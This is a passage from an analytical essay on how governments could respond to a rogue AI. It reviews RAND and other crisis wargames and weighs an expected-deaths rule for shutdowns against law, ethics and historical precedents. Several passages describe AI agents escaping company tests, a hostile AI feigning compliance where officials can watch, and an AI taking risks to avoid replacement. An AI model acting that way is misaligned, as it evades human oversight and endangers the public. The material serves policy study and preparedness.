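- planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles

The label is a little generous, because the minister in the invented case would have had some regrets about isolating a data centre that held hospital records if the warning had turned out to be false. But these measures are far less drastic than the widespread shutdown in Gruetzemacher's Class 2, and a government could prepare all of them without first deciding whether it believes rogue AI is a real threat.

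Uncertainty sometimes made the players more willing to act. They said that if they couldn't tell whether more attacks were coming, they would favour more aggressive responses and preventive action, even if it was disruptive. This is some evidence against the worry that officials would wait for better information. However, the players were already reacting to 26 deaths and a visible attack. A threat that had not yet hurt anyone would put much less pressure on them.

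Even when intelligence agencies are confident about who carried out an attack, officials may still have a lot to argue about. In one scenario from cyber wargames by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, the agencies blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guard with high confidence. Researchers asked the players at the end of each game whether the country was at war, and the answers were mixed, according to the CSIS report (republished by The Republic of Agora, 2025).

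### Shutdowns that nobody knew how to carry out

Players in every Robot Insurgency run wanted to selectively shut down systems that might be infected, but they doubted that the US government could. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. When they needed a list of infrastructure to protect or unplug, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. That list names whole parts of the economy, such as energy and water, so a committee can't use it to decide which pumping station to disconnect.

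The government would also need help from the companies that build and run the equipment, some of them abroad. Some players thought shutdown switches would have to be physically built into machines, because an AI that had compromised a machine might also have disabled a switch in its software. In two runs, the players discussed what earlier preparation would have helped, and raised concerns about security and civil rights if switches were put into a great many connected products. The AI Kill Switch Act would solve only part of the shutdown problem, because it covers expensive AI systems but not the pumps and vehicles that such a system might take over.

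The players also did not know how large the side effects of the measures they favoured would be. They expected significant effects on the economy and society, and asked for estimates. This matters for interpreting their choices, because someone who recommends a shutdown without knowing what it would do to hospitals hasn't yet decided that it is worth the harm.

In the second turn, players had fewer good options, and many said it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once the agents had spread so far. Every group wanted to counterattack but was unsure how. Every group also wanted backups from which to restore finance, food supply and health care. In one run, players pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the ordinary telephone and internet connections they would need to coordinate.

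Some players in every run also argued that defending against AI attacks would require more AI, and wanted a plan to keep developing AI while under attack. That could conflict with the plan to isolate data centres, since the researchers building the defences would need them too. Others wanted to understand the rogue AI's motives so they could communicate with it.

Two groups discussed what to tell the public, but neither reached agreement on what civilians should do. Some players thought people might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, as a form of civil defence. Others objected that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for the response. A government should probably settle this before a crisis, because people who are afraid of a robot in their home may not wait for instructions.

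### Did anyone accept mass casualties?

Smith and colleagues do not report any player accepting mass casualties. When players brainstormed ways to attack the rogue AI, their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, the most extreme idea recorded. Smith and colleagues do not say that anybody recommended such a weapon or estimated how many people it would kill. Players also wanted plans for targeted shutdowns to avoid catastrophic effects on American residents.

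The exercise doesn't show that the players refused, either. The scenario gives only one death toll, 26, and a long regional blackout could kill far more people than that. Anyone who favoured a wide shutdown was therefore risking lives, but there is no sign that any group had to compare the deaths from a shutdown with the deaths from waiting. The notetakers were looking for key issues, missing capabilities and plans that needed writing, so they might not have recorded a player's reluctant acceptance of, say, 10,000 deaths.

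Deaths seem to change how people play. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the game designer Yuna Wong describes an exercise in which China faced the United States, Japan and South Korea, all with autonomous weapons. The designers had speculated that robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. When people died in the game, it "really raised the temperature," and she says it was a different game from then on. The CSIS team similarly expected players to need to see a high death toll before choosing a strong military response, though it expected fear of escalation to restrain them more against a powerful rival than against a weaker one.

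However, an enemy causes these deaths. They may make officials angrier and more willing to act, but they are very weak evidence of how many deaths officials would accept from their own measures. A leader might retaliate for 26 deaths in Los Angeles and still refuse to cut power to a city if she expected the outage to kill 26 patients.

### Longer games and other crises

Several other groups have run AI exercises, but most of these don't focus on what officials would choose in a crisis. Intelligence Rising, a strategy game that academics have developed since 2018, covers the years of competition before a crisis. It began as free-form role-play and now has more structure, with cards and dice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws lessons from 43 games and almost 200 hours of play.

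According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the main pattern in the game it covers is that runaway competition leads players to adopt unsafe technologies recklessly. If real governments behave the same way, they may reach an emergency with few safeguards and a habit of accepting risk. But the game's lessons come from a structured interview with its three senior facilitators. Although they have seen far more play than RAND's notetakers saw in four runs, their recollections are weaker evidence than a count of what players chose.

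The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, runs tabletop games that can last more than six hours. Players' accounts show how much the results depend on the organisers. One player felt that the success of creative strategies depended on the game master's quick rulings, and wished it were decided by a faithful simulation. Another described a game that began with an unusually competent American government that was unusually worried about AI and was leading an international agreement to pause development. Because the agreement was part of the set-up, the game could test what might follow from it but gave no evidence that governments would sign one.

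An exercise in IST's *Responding to the Unknown* starts earlier in the crisis than RAND's Robot Insurgency, which opens with an obvious attack. The IST players begin with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. This seems more realistic, because they must first decide whether anything has happened. Signs of foreign interference and of vulnerable infrastructure emerge later.

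RAND itself has run many more games on the same platform. *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* covers 26 of them, played between June 2025 and February 2026. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 that were held in Europe or had European scenarios, some of which may be among the 26. Both studies describe the capabilities and plans that players thought they would need.

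A third study, RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, found the same difficulty with attribution in a crisis without a rogue AI. Seven groups again played the Principals Committee, this time against a Chinese campaign that exploited American anger about AI and ended in physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to attribute the campaign and choose a response in time to be useful. This makes the finding about attribution somewhat more convincing, but it isn't quite an independent confirmation, because some of the same team ran the games using the same method, and the players included law students.

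### Exercises with governments

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held the federal government's first AI tabletop exercise in June 2024. According to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*, more than 50 experts from agencies and companies spent four hours practising how to share information and coordinate a response to a security incident in a system that used AI. This practice would be useful in the early stages of a loss of control over an AI, but nobody had to consider shutting down a region's networks.

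RAND's video *Inverted Rook* (2026) describes a more demanding wargame, which is not about AI. RAND has led it with federal, state and local officials. The scenario combines attacks on banks, ports and the power grid with a war abroad involving the United States. The wargame's designers found that many emergency systems suit a disaster in one region and could break down in a long crisis, when U.S. states hold back resources for themselves. Officials may also be unable to tell whether several failures are an attack or a coincidence.

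These lessons apply equally if a government cuts its own country's power, because emergency managers would face the same shortages as after an enemy attack. In a response to rogue AI, they might have to cope for months. The game therefore offers some evidence about whether a country could endure containment, but not about whether its leaders would order it.

### What AI companies plan for

AI companies have also been preparing for a disaster, though mainly for its political consequences. In October 2026 Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after a catastrophic AI event. According to *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of the article, the executives thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power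 and water. The attack might come from a swarm of agents that escaped from a company's internal tests or from a person misusing a released model.

Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company held preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios, which "are not treated as inevitable." Some security professionals are sceptical of the more extreme warnings. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* quotes Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, calling the idea that a swarm of agents could take over the internet "far-fetched."

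The companies' planners assumed that Democrats would quickly try to shut AI down after a disaster but would find it hard, because the economy depends on building AI infrastructure and anyone can already download many models. Much of their planning was about how to educate members of Congress and influence the laws that politicians would pursue after the disaster.

This prediction is weak evidence about how states would respond, because it comes from companies with a strong interest in not being shut down. But it suggests that people close to the technology expect governments to attempt drastic measures after a disaster. A Democratic aide made a similar prediction, citing how the parties cooperated during COVID and the 2008 financial crisis. Axios describes no exercise in which a company practised stopping its own agents. That would be the most useful exercise for a government to know about,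 since the government might depend on the company's engineers to carry out a shutdown.

### How much the exercises can prove

RAND's fifty players deliberated in groups, so one persuasive former deputy secretary could change a dozen opinions at once. The sample is effectively four committee discussions, and RAND made small changes to the scenario between them.

The lack of real stakes could distort choices in either direction. Players might be bolder than they would be in office, because they won't have to live through a blackout they recommend. They might also be more passive, because they can spend two hours asking for information and never have to give an order. It isn't clear which effect is larger, so readers can't correct for the distortion by assuming that real officials would be a bit more cautious.

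Some results follow from the scenario's design. RAND deliberately emphasised loss of control and decided how far the agents had spread by the second turn, so it is unsurprising that many players thought an effective response might be impossible. Vermeer, who studied electromagnetic pulses as a way to stop a rogue AI, also wrote the Robot Insurgency study with three others. That both include pulse weapons is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem that officials would think of them independently.

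The biggest weakness for predicting officials' choices is the lack of a control condition. To test whether a rogue AI makes officials more willing to accept disruption, researchers would need to give other groups the same scenario with a human attacker. They could test how much the death toll matters by telling some groups that 26 people had died and others that 26,000 had.

Crisis games can be run as controlled experiments. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes games in early 2023 that were designed as a randomised controlled trial. The players had at least ten years' experience in national security, and the researchers varied what the players knew about a rival power's use of AI. The CSIS cyber team wanted to run more games, varying the death toll, the attribution and the opponent's strength separately. RAND's team had completed 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025. If it had used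 them all on two versions of one scenario, it could have compared 26 groups with 26 others, but it would have learned much less about the other crises.

However, Rich Girven, writing for RAND's research team, describes its goal as "not prediction but preparedness." CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* likewise accepts that games cannot predict the future and adds that most analysts can't either. On this view, an exercise succeeds if it reveals a missing plan or a difficult trade-off while there is still time to address it.

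*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), by the designers of Intelligence Rising, cites role-play's record of useful forecasts in fields such as business and politics. Forecasters in those fields can compare their predictions with what happened. No one has been able to do that for a rogue AI that threatens human survival, so a good record in those fields doesn't justify much confidence in role-play forecasts of such a crisis.

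RAND's defence is good, but it also limits how others should use the results. The exercises are fairly strong evidence that the players lacked a targeted way to shut down dangerous systems, and much weaker evidence that a president would use one. Even the gaps the players found need checking, because they had only two hours and no departments to consult. Officials could ask grid operators now what they can disconnect, as a real energy secretary could in a crisis.

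## When would extreme measures be justified?

The players in RAND's exercises do not seem to have compared the deaths a shutdown would cause with the deaths it might prevent. A government could make that comparison with a simple rule, but the rule alone can't settle whether extreme measures are justified, because many philosophers and some courts think a state may never do certain things to innocent people. The evidence in this section consists of calculations with invented numbers, moral arguments, and legal rulings about other dangers. It is about what a government ought to do, and only indirectly about what it would do.

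### The expected-deaths rule

The rule needs four quantities:

- N is the number of people the threat would kill.
- p is the probability that the threat is real and would kill them.
- e is the fraction of that risk that the measure removes.
- D is the number of deaths the measure causes.

If the government does nothing, the expected number of deaths is p × N. The measure prevents a fraction e of those deaths, and causes D deaths whether or not the threat is real. The government should therefore act when

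p × e × N > D

Suppose a hostile AI would kill all 8 billion people on Earth, and a worldwide blackout would kill 80 million, or 1 per cent as many. The blackout would then be justified only if p × e exceeded 1 per cent. These figures only show how the rule works, because nobody has produced a serious estimate of either p or D.

To find p, suppose officials think before any alarm that there is a 1 per cent chance of such a threat. Their detection system raises the alarm for 90 per cent of real threats, and for 5 per cent of harmless situations. In 10,000 situations like this one:

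- 100 are real threats, and the system catches 90 of them.
- 9,900 are harmless, and the system raises a false alarm in 495 of them.
- Of the 585 alarms, 90 are real, and 90 ÷ 585 is about 15 per cent.

After an alarm from a fairly good detector, the threat is still probably not real, because the chance that it is real is only 15 per cent. A blackout that removes 10 per cent of the risk would still pass the test. It would lower the overall risk by 1.5 percentage points, which would save an expected 123 million lives, and it would cause 80 million deaths. A blackout that removes only 5 per cent of the risk would fail, because it would save an expected 62 million lives.

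The blackout that passes the rule is still hard to accept. About 85 per cent of the alarms are false, and if e is the chance that the blackout stops the AI completely, the blackout fails nine times out of ten when the threat is real. The government would then kill 80 million people and save nobody in more than 98 cases out of 100. The rule recommends the blackout because it would save nearly everyone in the remaining cases.

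The rule also assigns an N of zero to an AI that takes permanent control without killing anyone, even though that would be an existential threat. Some people would include in N all the future generations that extinction would prevent. That makes N so large that almost any measure passes, however many people it kills, which seems to me a good reason to be suspicious of the calculation.

### What changes the answer

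Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result.

| Case | p after the alarm | e | Expected lives saved | Deaths caused | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 15% | 10% | 123 million | 80 million | Yes |
| Less effective blackout | 15% | 5% | 62 million | 80 million | No |
| Less effective blackout, but half as deadly | 15% | 5% | 62 million | 40 million | Yes |
| Prior of 0.1% instead of 1% | 2% | 10% | 14 million | 80 million | No |
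| False-alarm rate of 1% instead of 5% | 48% | 5% | 190 million | 80 million | Yes |
| 10% chance of also starting a war that kills 1 billion | 15% | 10% | 123 million | 180 million | No |

The prior is the weakest input because there is no record of past takeovers to calculate it from. Two honest advisers could easily differ by a factor of ten, which is enough to change the decision in the example. A government could at least measure the false-alarm rate beforehand by running the detector on systems it has good reason to think are harmless.

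If closing the known data centres would already remove most of the risk, officials should count only the further reduction from a blackout in its e. The value of e can also be negative. Vermeer worried that an electromagnetic pulse might hurt the defenders more than the AI. If so, no value of p or N could justify it, and the pulse would be a worse choice the more certain officials were of the threat.

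A government might also count only its own citizens. For a country of 340 million people, about the population of the United States, the result would then depend on where the blackout's victims lived. If they were spread evenly around the world, the deaths caused and the deaths prevented would shrink in the same proportion, and the answer would stay the same. If all 80 million lived at home, the blackout would not be justified even if it were certain to work, because it would save an expected 51 million citizens (15 per cent of 340 million). If they all lived abroad, D would be zero and almost any measure would seem justified. A government that reasoned this way would be too reluctant to switch off its own grid and much too willing to black out other countries.

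### Waiting while the AI spreads

Officials can usually wait for more evidence. If a second detector with the same error rates but independent errors also raised the alarm, p would rise from 15 per cent to 77 per cent. If it did not, the government would probably have avoided a terrible mistake by waiting. But the AI may spread in the meantime, and a later blackout would then remove less of the risk.

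In the example, acting at once produces a net expected gain of 43 million lives. If officials wait for a second independent test and act only if it also raises the alarm, the gain is 96 million, provided the delay does no harm. Waiting remains the better choice until the delay has cut the blackout's effectiveness, e, by almost half, from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent.

This surprisingly strong case for patience depends on the measure being a poor one. If the blackout started with an e of 20 per cent, waiting would stop being worthwhile once e fell to about 16 per cent. The case also assumes that the tests are independent, which is a demanding assumption because two agencies reading the same logs don't provide two separate tests.

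A case from Germany shows what waiting can achieve. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* describes how an armed man took over a small aircraft in January 2003, circled above Frankfurt's banking district, and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. The authorities evacuated the city centre and sent up fighter jets. After about half an hour, they realised that he was confused and acting alone. He landed without resisting.

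The evacuation was useful whether or not the threat was real, and it made waiting safer. The German law before the court also required the air force to try to warn and divert an aircraft before firing on it. This test does little harm to an innocent pilot, who can turn away. An AI company ordered to disconnect its system can pass a similar test by complying, but a hostile AI can pass it too, by obeying only on the machines that officials can see.

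### Resilience and the willingness to act

Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a drastic shutdown if they know society can survive it. He proposes reducing the harm done by even the most extreme measures, so that their benefits unambiguously outweigh the risk of inaction.

Resilience lowers D in the rule. The blackout with an e of 5 per cent fails if it would kill 80 million people, but passes if food stores, backup power and medical supplies have cut the toll to 40 million, even though the AI and the evidence available to officials are the same. A government can therefore build up these supplies years in advance so that a shutdown could be justified, without knowing whether it will ever need one.

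Gruetzemacher thinks food is the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. He says no state has acted on that research. He also doubts that governments' plans for large-scale emergencies are as sound as they look.

His claim about leaders is plausible, but he doesn't test it. A president might not believe an official's estimate of D, or might refuse to order a blackout that would kill even a hundred thousand people. If shutdowns killed fewer people, governments would also be tempted to act on weaker alarms. Under the rule, they should, if their estimates of p are about right. If they habitually exaggerate the threat, resilience will lead to more needless shutdowns, though each will kill fewer people.

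Gruetzemacher expects deterrence to be a second benefit. An AI considering a takeover might hold back if it believed that people would switch off the infrastructure it needs, and that threat is more believable if people can endure the shutdown. This could work on a system that has something to gain by waiting. But he notes that a system that expects its makers to replace it soon may take large risks and would be much harder to deter. Neither benefit applies to automatic circuit-breakers, which need no leader's permission.

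### Would the bystanders die anyway?

People sometimes defend drastic measures by arguing that the victims would have died anyway. On this view, if the AI is going to kill everyone, patients who die in a blackout lose only a little time.

The rule can account for this by excluding deaths that the AI would have caused even with the blackout in place. Those deaths occur when the threat is real and the measure fails, which has a probability of p × (1 − e). In the original example this is about 14 per cent, so the deaths to count against the blackout fall from 80 million to 69 million. This reduction is fairly small, and the 5 per cent blackout still does not satisfy the rule.

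After a single alarm, then, the bystanders would probably survive without a blackout. The argument that they would die anyway is strong only when p is high. After the second alarm, with p at 77 per cent and e at 10 per cent, the discount reduces the count from 80 million to about 25 million, but by then the blackout passes easily without it. The argument is weakest when the evidence is uncertain, which is when officials would most want to use it. It would matter more to someone who rejects the rule and thinks that killing innocent people is normally wrong whatever the totals.

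### Supreme emergency

The best-known exception to that view comes from the ethics of war. The American philosopher Michael Walzer thinks that armies must not attack civilians except in what he calls a "supreme emergency." According to Lund's summary in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”* (2011), the doctrine allows a nation fighting a just war to attack enemy civilians indiscriminately if this is necessary to avoid an imminent and morally disastrous defeat. The usual example is Britain's bombing of German cities early in the Second World War.

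A hostile AI about to exterminate humanity would be a moral disaster by anyone's standard. But the doctrine requires stronger evidence than the expected-deaths rule does. A blackout is hard to describe as necessary to avoid an imminent disaster when there is an 85 per cent chance that no disaster is coming, so the two approaches lead to different conclusions about the original example.

The victims would also differ, since Walzer's exception concerns the civilians of an enemy nation, while a blackout would kill a government's own citizens or those of countries that had done nothing wrong. But if these people would almost certainly die anyway, the case for acting is in one respect stronger than Britain's, because most German civilians would have survived a British defeat.

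Lund reports the charge that the doctrine contradicts Walzer's own criticisms of utilitarianism and terrorism, but thinks Walzer can answer it. Colaner finds the doctrine's advice paradoxical because it tells soldiers both that they may never target civilians and that they sometimes may. Igor Primoratz, in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, calls Walzer's view vague and unacceptable as it stands, but also finds several of the alternatives offered by Walzer's critics unattractive.

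The objection that such a rule is paradoxical seems weaker to me than the objection that it is vague. A rule can coherently hold until the stakes pass some very high threshold. But a minister needs to know where the threshold is and how sure she has to be that she has reached it. She can't tell from the word "imminent" whether to act when she is 15 per cent sure or wait until she is 77 per cent sure.

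*Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* (Bellamy, 2004) describes another reading, in which a supreme emergency is a moral tragedy and every option involves a serious wrong. On this reading, the minister would not have a clear conscience just because the victims were doomed. She might choose the blackout and still owe their families an account of what she did.

Jeremy Waldron, in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, considers whether a country's enemies could use the same plea. This is a practical worry for AI, because if every state may take extreme measures when it believes that humanity is in danger, the decision falls to whichever state is most easily alarmed. Suppose ten states each have a detector with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, and their errors are independent. When there is no threat, the chance that at least one state gets a false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰,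 or about 40 per cent.

### The German airliner ruling

In January 2005 a new German law allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner if the hijackers were going to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop them. Six people challenged the provision in the Federal Constitutional Court, which struck it down the following year.

The court decided that shooting down innocent passengers violates their right to life and human dignity, because the state would be treating them as mere objects in an operation to save others. Lepsius, a legal scholar, sums up the ruling by saying that the German constitution "definitely" does not permit security to override individual lives in this way.

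The court gave two reasons for rejecting the argument that the passengers were doomed anyway. A person's life has the same protection however little of it remains, and officials would usually know too little about the situation to be sure that the passengers couldn't be saved. The court also dismissed the idea that passengers accept the risk when they board, calling it "an entirely preposterous fiction."

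This reasoning would seem to rule out a law that let ministers order a blackout knowing that hospital patients would die. Arguing that the deaths are only a side effect of cutting the power would probably not help the government, because the passengers' deaths were likewise a side effect of destroying the aircraft, and that did not persuade the court.

A better reply is that the passengers had nothing to gain from the shooting, whereas everyone might gain from a blackout that stopped the AI. If the blackout's risks fell equally on everyone, a measure that passed the expected-deaths rule would reduce each person's own chance of dying. In the original example, each person's risk of dying from the AI would fall by 1.5 percentage points, and their risk of dying from the blackout would rise by 1 percentage point. That looks much less like using some people to save others. But the risks would not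 fall equally, and the reply fails for someone like a patient on a ventilator, who might face almost certain death.

The court did not decide whether people might have a duty to sacrifice their lives when this is the only way to protect society from an attack aimed at its destruction. It didn't need to, because the law dealt with ordinary crimes and accidents, and even a politically motivated hijacking does not threaten the existence of the state. A hostile AI that threatened human survival could easily raise this question, and German ministers would then have to act without knowing whether the constitution allowed it.

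The court's reasoning about dignity would not protect the AI. The court found that using force against an unmanned aircraft, or one carrying only the attackers, was compatible with the right to life and human dignity. It still struck down the whole provision, because the federal government had no constitutional power to pass such a law. It also noted that such force should not be used if debris would certainly harm people in densely populated areas below. By this standard, a state could probably close an isolated data centre but not black out a city.

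### Nuclear weapons and the survival of a state

Measures that affect other countries also raise questions of international law. The most extreme such measure is the high-altitude nuclear explosion that Vermeer studied. The International Court of Justice's *Menace ou emploi d'armes nucléaires* (1996), an advisory opinion on whether a state may ever threaten or use nuclear weapons, confirms that force in self-defence must be necessary and proportionate. It adds that even proportionate force must obey humanitarian law, which forbids attacking civilians or using weapons that cannot distinguish them from military targets.

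*Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) is the United Nations' summary of an opinion by the International Court of Justice. The court found that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but it could not "conclude definitively" whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this finding, and the president's casting vote decided it. Some of the seven dissenters thought that nuclear weapons were always illegal, while another, Judge Guillaume, thought a state could use them if it had no other way to survive.

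The International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons left open whether a state could lawfully use them to save itself. I don't think the opinion supports using them to save everyone. The court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, warned against treating its uncertainty as permission, and wrote that it would be very rash to put the survival of a state above the survival of humanity. Using nuclear weapons against a hostile AI might protect both, but only if the explosions stopped the AI and did not start a nuclear war.

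Self-defence is also a response to an armed attack, and the countries under the pulse would not have attacked anyone. The opinion does not discuss whether it matters that their people would die anyway. The rules it describes do not give doomed civilians less protection, so the argument that it matters would have to rely on the same unsettled exception for survival. The court told states to bear the risk of escalation in mind but declined to put a number on it. The expected-deaths rule requires that number, and the last row of the table shows that a 10 per cent chance of war can be enough to make a measure unjustifiable.

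### Necessity

If a government broke an international obligation by less violent means, such as cutting another country's undersea cable or hacking into a foreign data centre, it could plead necessity. The UN's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) set two main conditions for this plea. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states it affects or of the international community as a whole.

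These conditions do not require a state to minimize deaths. A measure that saved a billion people could still fail them because it seriously harmed one country, or because a slower but gentler measure would also have worked. A state that cuts the cable but fails to stop the AI may also find it hard to argue that cutting the cable was the only way to stop it.

The plea of necessity is of little use for the nuclear option. The International Law Commission (2001), the UN body of legal experts that wrote the articles, explains that the law on the use of force has its own provisions for necessity. The plea also cannot excuse a breach of the most basic rules of international law, such as the ban on aggression. A state that contributed to the emergency cannot use the plea either, which might prevent a country whose own companies had built the AI from relying on it.

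The articles do not address whether a state could argue that it impaired nothing because the people it harmed would have died anyway. The state would at least have to prove that they would have died, since the International Law Commission's commentary puts the burden of proof on the state that wants the excuse. That is very hard to prove if the catastrophe never happened. The state also could not rely on a claim that the other country would have agreed, because consent counts only if it was actually given. States therefore have good reason to ask for consent before an emergency.

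A state that successfully pleads necessity may still have to pay compensation, and it must return to its obligations as soon as the necessity ends. If the threat was a hostile AI, it may be unclear when that is.

### Why leaders may depart from the rule

A government could accept the rule but not follow it. I know of no study that tests this for anything like a rogue AI, so the reasons below are informed guesses.

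Fear of blame gives ministers a strong reason to do too little. If a minister orders a blackout, identifiable people will die and the order will be traceable to her. If she waits, she will probably escape blame, because the alarm is probably false. If it is real, there may be no one left to blame her. Even a blackout that stopped the AI early would look bad, because it would leave 80 million dead and little evidence that the threat had been serious. Legal uncertainty adds to the pressure, since the German court did not decide whether a minister who gave the order to shoot anyway would be guilty of a crime.

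She may also distrust the numbers, with good reason, because a 15 per cent probability that depends on a guessed prior is less reliable than a forecast of a 15 per cent chance of rain. She might reasonably demand a margin of safety before killing anyone based on such an estimate. But if she treats every unproven threat as having zero probability, she will never act in time against an AI that hides.

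Panic can also lead states to act too early. A German pilots' association told the court that an order to shoot down a plane would tend to come too early and rest on uncertain facts, and the court found no reason to think this unrealistic. The cabin crews' organisation added that the situation on board could change within minutes or even seconds, too fast for the people deciding on the ground to be kept informed. RAND's players were also sometimes bolder when they were uncertain.

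Leaders may also overreact for less excusable reasons, such as wanting to look decisive or overlooking deaths in countries whose people cannot vote for them. An agency that has just missed a threat will probably want to avoid missing another, so it may lower its standard for raising the alarm without telling the minister that the false-alarm rate has gone up.

The more likely error probably depends on what people can see. With no visible harm, the certain deaths from a shutdown will dominate the discussion, and a cabinet will tend to wait too long. After a frightening attack, the same cabinet may accept measures it would have refused a week earlier, even if it has learned very little from the attack about whether those measures would work. Estimating D and e for particular shutdowns before anyone is frightened would help with both errors. It would also give officials time to discover that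 some options fail the test at any value of p.

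## Have states accepted mass disruption or deaths in past emergencies?

The expected-deaths rule describes how a calm government might decide. In real emergencies, governments have flooded their own farmland, grounded every civilian aircraft and cut whole populations off from the internet. They have also waited despite good warnings. None of them faced a rogue AI, so their decisions are better evidence of what leaders will do under pressure than of what would stop a rogue AI. The main cases differ in who suffered and how sure leaders were of the threat.

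| Case | Threat as leaders saw it | How sure they were | Who bore most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| China floods the Yellow River plain, 1938 | Defeat by Japan | Nearly certain | Chinese villagers |
| US nuclear war plans, 1961 | War with the Soviet Union | Hypothetical | Soviet and Chinese civilians, had the war happened |
| US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 | More hijacked aircraft | Sure of the attack, unsure of its extent | Air travellers |
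| COVID-19 closures, 2020 | An epidemic | Sure that it was spreading, unsure how deadly it was | Each state's own residents |
| Iran's wartime internet blackout, 2026 | Foreign attack | Sure of the attack; the danger from the internet is disputed | Iranians |

### The Yellow River flood

In early June 1938 the Japanese army was closing in on Zhengzhou, a railway junction in central China. From there it could turn south towards Wuhan, where Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government had moved after losing its capital. According to *Yellow River flood, 1938-47*, an essay by the Oxford historian Muscolino, Chinese leaders feared that Wuhan would fall within days, that the government might not get out in time, and that China would probably have to surrender. They decided to break the Yellow River's dikes to block the army with a flood.

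Soldiers tried and failed twice between 4 and 6 June to open the dike at one site. Chiang telephoned his commanders to make sure they carried out the order. On 9 June the river broke through at another site, when the Japanese were less than 50 kilometres away.

The authorities warned only the people living next to the breach, because a wider warning might have reached the Japanese and made them hurry. A government preparing to shut down its networks could face the same choice. If it told every hospital to get ready, a hostile AI that could read the hospitals' email would learn of the plan too. Estimates of deaths from a shutdown may therefore be too low if they assume people will have time to prepare.

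A study published in 1948 estimated that 893,303 people died and 3.9 million were displaced. The death toll is less certain than it looks, because nobody could count properly during the war, and some other estimates are about half as high. Many people drowned, but Muscolino writes that far more died of illness or hunger in the months and years that followed. Chiang's officers could open the dike in a few days but could not close it once the Japanese had changed their plans, and engineers did not return the river to its old course until 1947.

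The Japanese responded to the flood by giving up their march west and attacking along the Yangzi River instead. They took Wuhan that October, but by then the Nationalist government had withdrawn further inland and could carry on the war. Some scholars think the flood delayed the city's fall by several months. If so, it helped China's defence, though nobody can say whether China would have surrendered without it.

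During the war the Nationalists claimed that Japanese bombs had broken the dikes. After 1945, when the truth came out, they presented the flood as a sacrifice for the nation. Fear of blame may make a minister reluctant to order a deadly shutdown, but this case suggests she could tell the public that the AI had caused the blackout, and it might take years for anyone to prove otherwise.

### Planning to kill hundreds of millions

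American war planners in 1961 expected to kill far more people, nearly all of them foreigners. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011), a post on the blog of the National Security Archive, describes a report that the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that June, during a crisis over Berlin. If the United States used its full nuclear force, it would kill 108 million of the 217 million people in the Soviet Union and 104 million in China. Another 2.6 million would die in Poland, where the Soviet Union had air defences. (The report gives the Soviet share as 54 per cent, which would be 117 million, so at least one of its figures is wrong.)

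Daniel Ellsberg, then a consultant to the Defense Department, remembered a much higher estimate. In *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* (2009), he writes that the Joint Chiefs told the White House to expect 325 million deaths in the Soviet Union and China within six months, and roughly 600 million worldwide. About 100 million of those deaths would have been from fallout in mostly neutral countries such as Finland and India. Burr (2023), who studies declassified nuclear records, says the document containing this estimate has not been found. The lower figures are therefore safer to use, though they may well be underestimates because the planners left out deaths from fire.

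These numbers followed from a planning rule, and nobody seems to have judged them acceptable beforehand. The rule required a 95 per cent chance of destroying each target that directly threatened the United States, so planners aimed several weapons at some targets. The plan also had little flexibility, and according to Ellsberg it would have struck China's large cities even if China had no part in the war. A plan for shutting down an AI could grow in the same way if it required near certainty of reaching every computer that the AI might be using. Each extra power cut would look reasonable, but the total disruption could be enormous.

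The plan is strong evidence that a democracy will prepare to kill on this scale, but much weaker evidence that a president would give the order, since its main purpose was to deter the Soviet Union and no president carried it out. Burr describes leaders who became strongly averse to using nuclear weapons. Richard Nixon, for example, asked for smaller options because of the huge casualty estimates.

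In 1962 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara refused to give the air force enough weapons to disarm the Soviet Union by striking first. He told President Kennedy that about 100 Soviet missiles would survive such a strike and could kill roughly 50 million Americans. He did not consider this an "acceptable" level of damage, and Kennedy let his decision stand. The United States already had a plan that would kill twice as many Soviet citizens.

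Ellsberg also describes a precedent for Gruetzemacher's idea of a default shutdown when communications fail. President Eisenhower had secretly allowed regional commanders to use nuclear weapons in a crisis if they lost contact with Washington, and the commander in the Pacific had given the same authority to commanders below him. Each of these links failed about once a day. The arrangement did not start a war, perhaps because it allowed commanders to act but did not require them to. An automatic shutdown would leave no room for such discretion, so a broken cable could trigger it.

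### Two orders on 11 September

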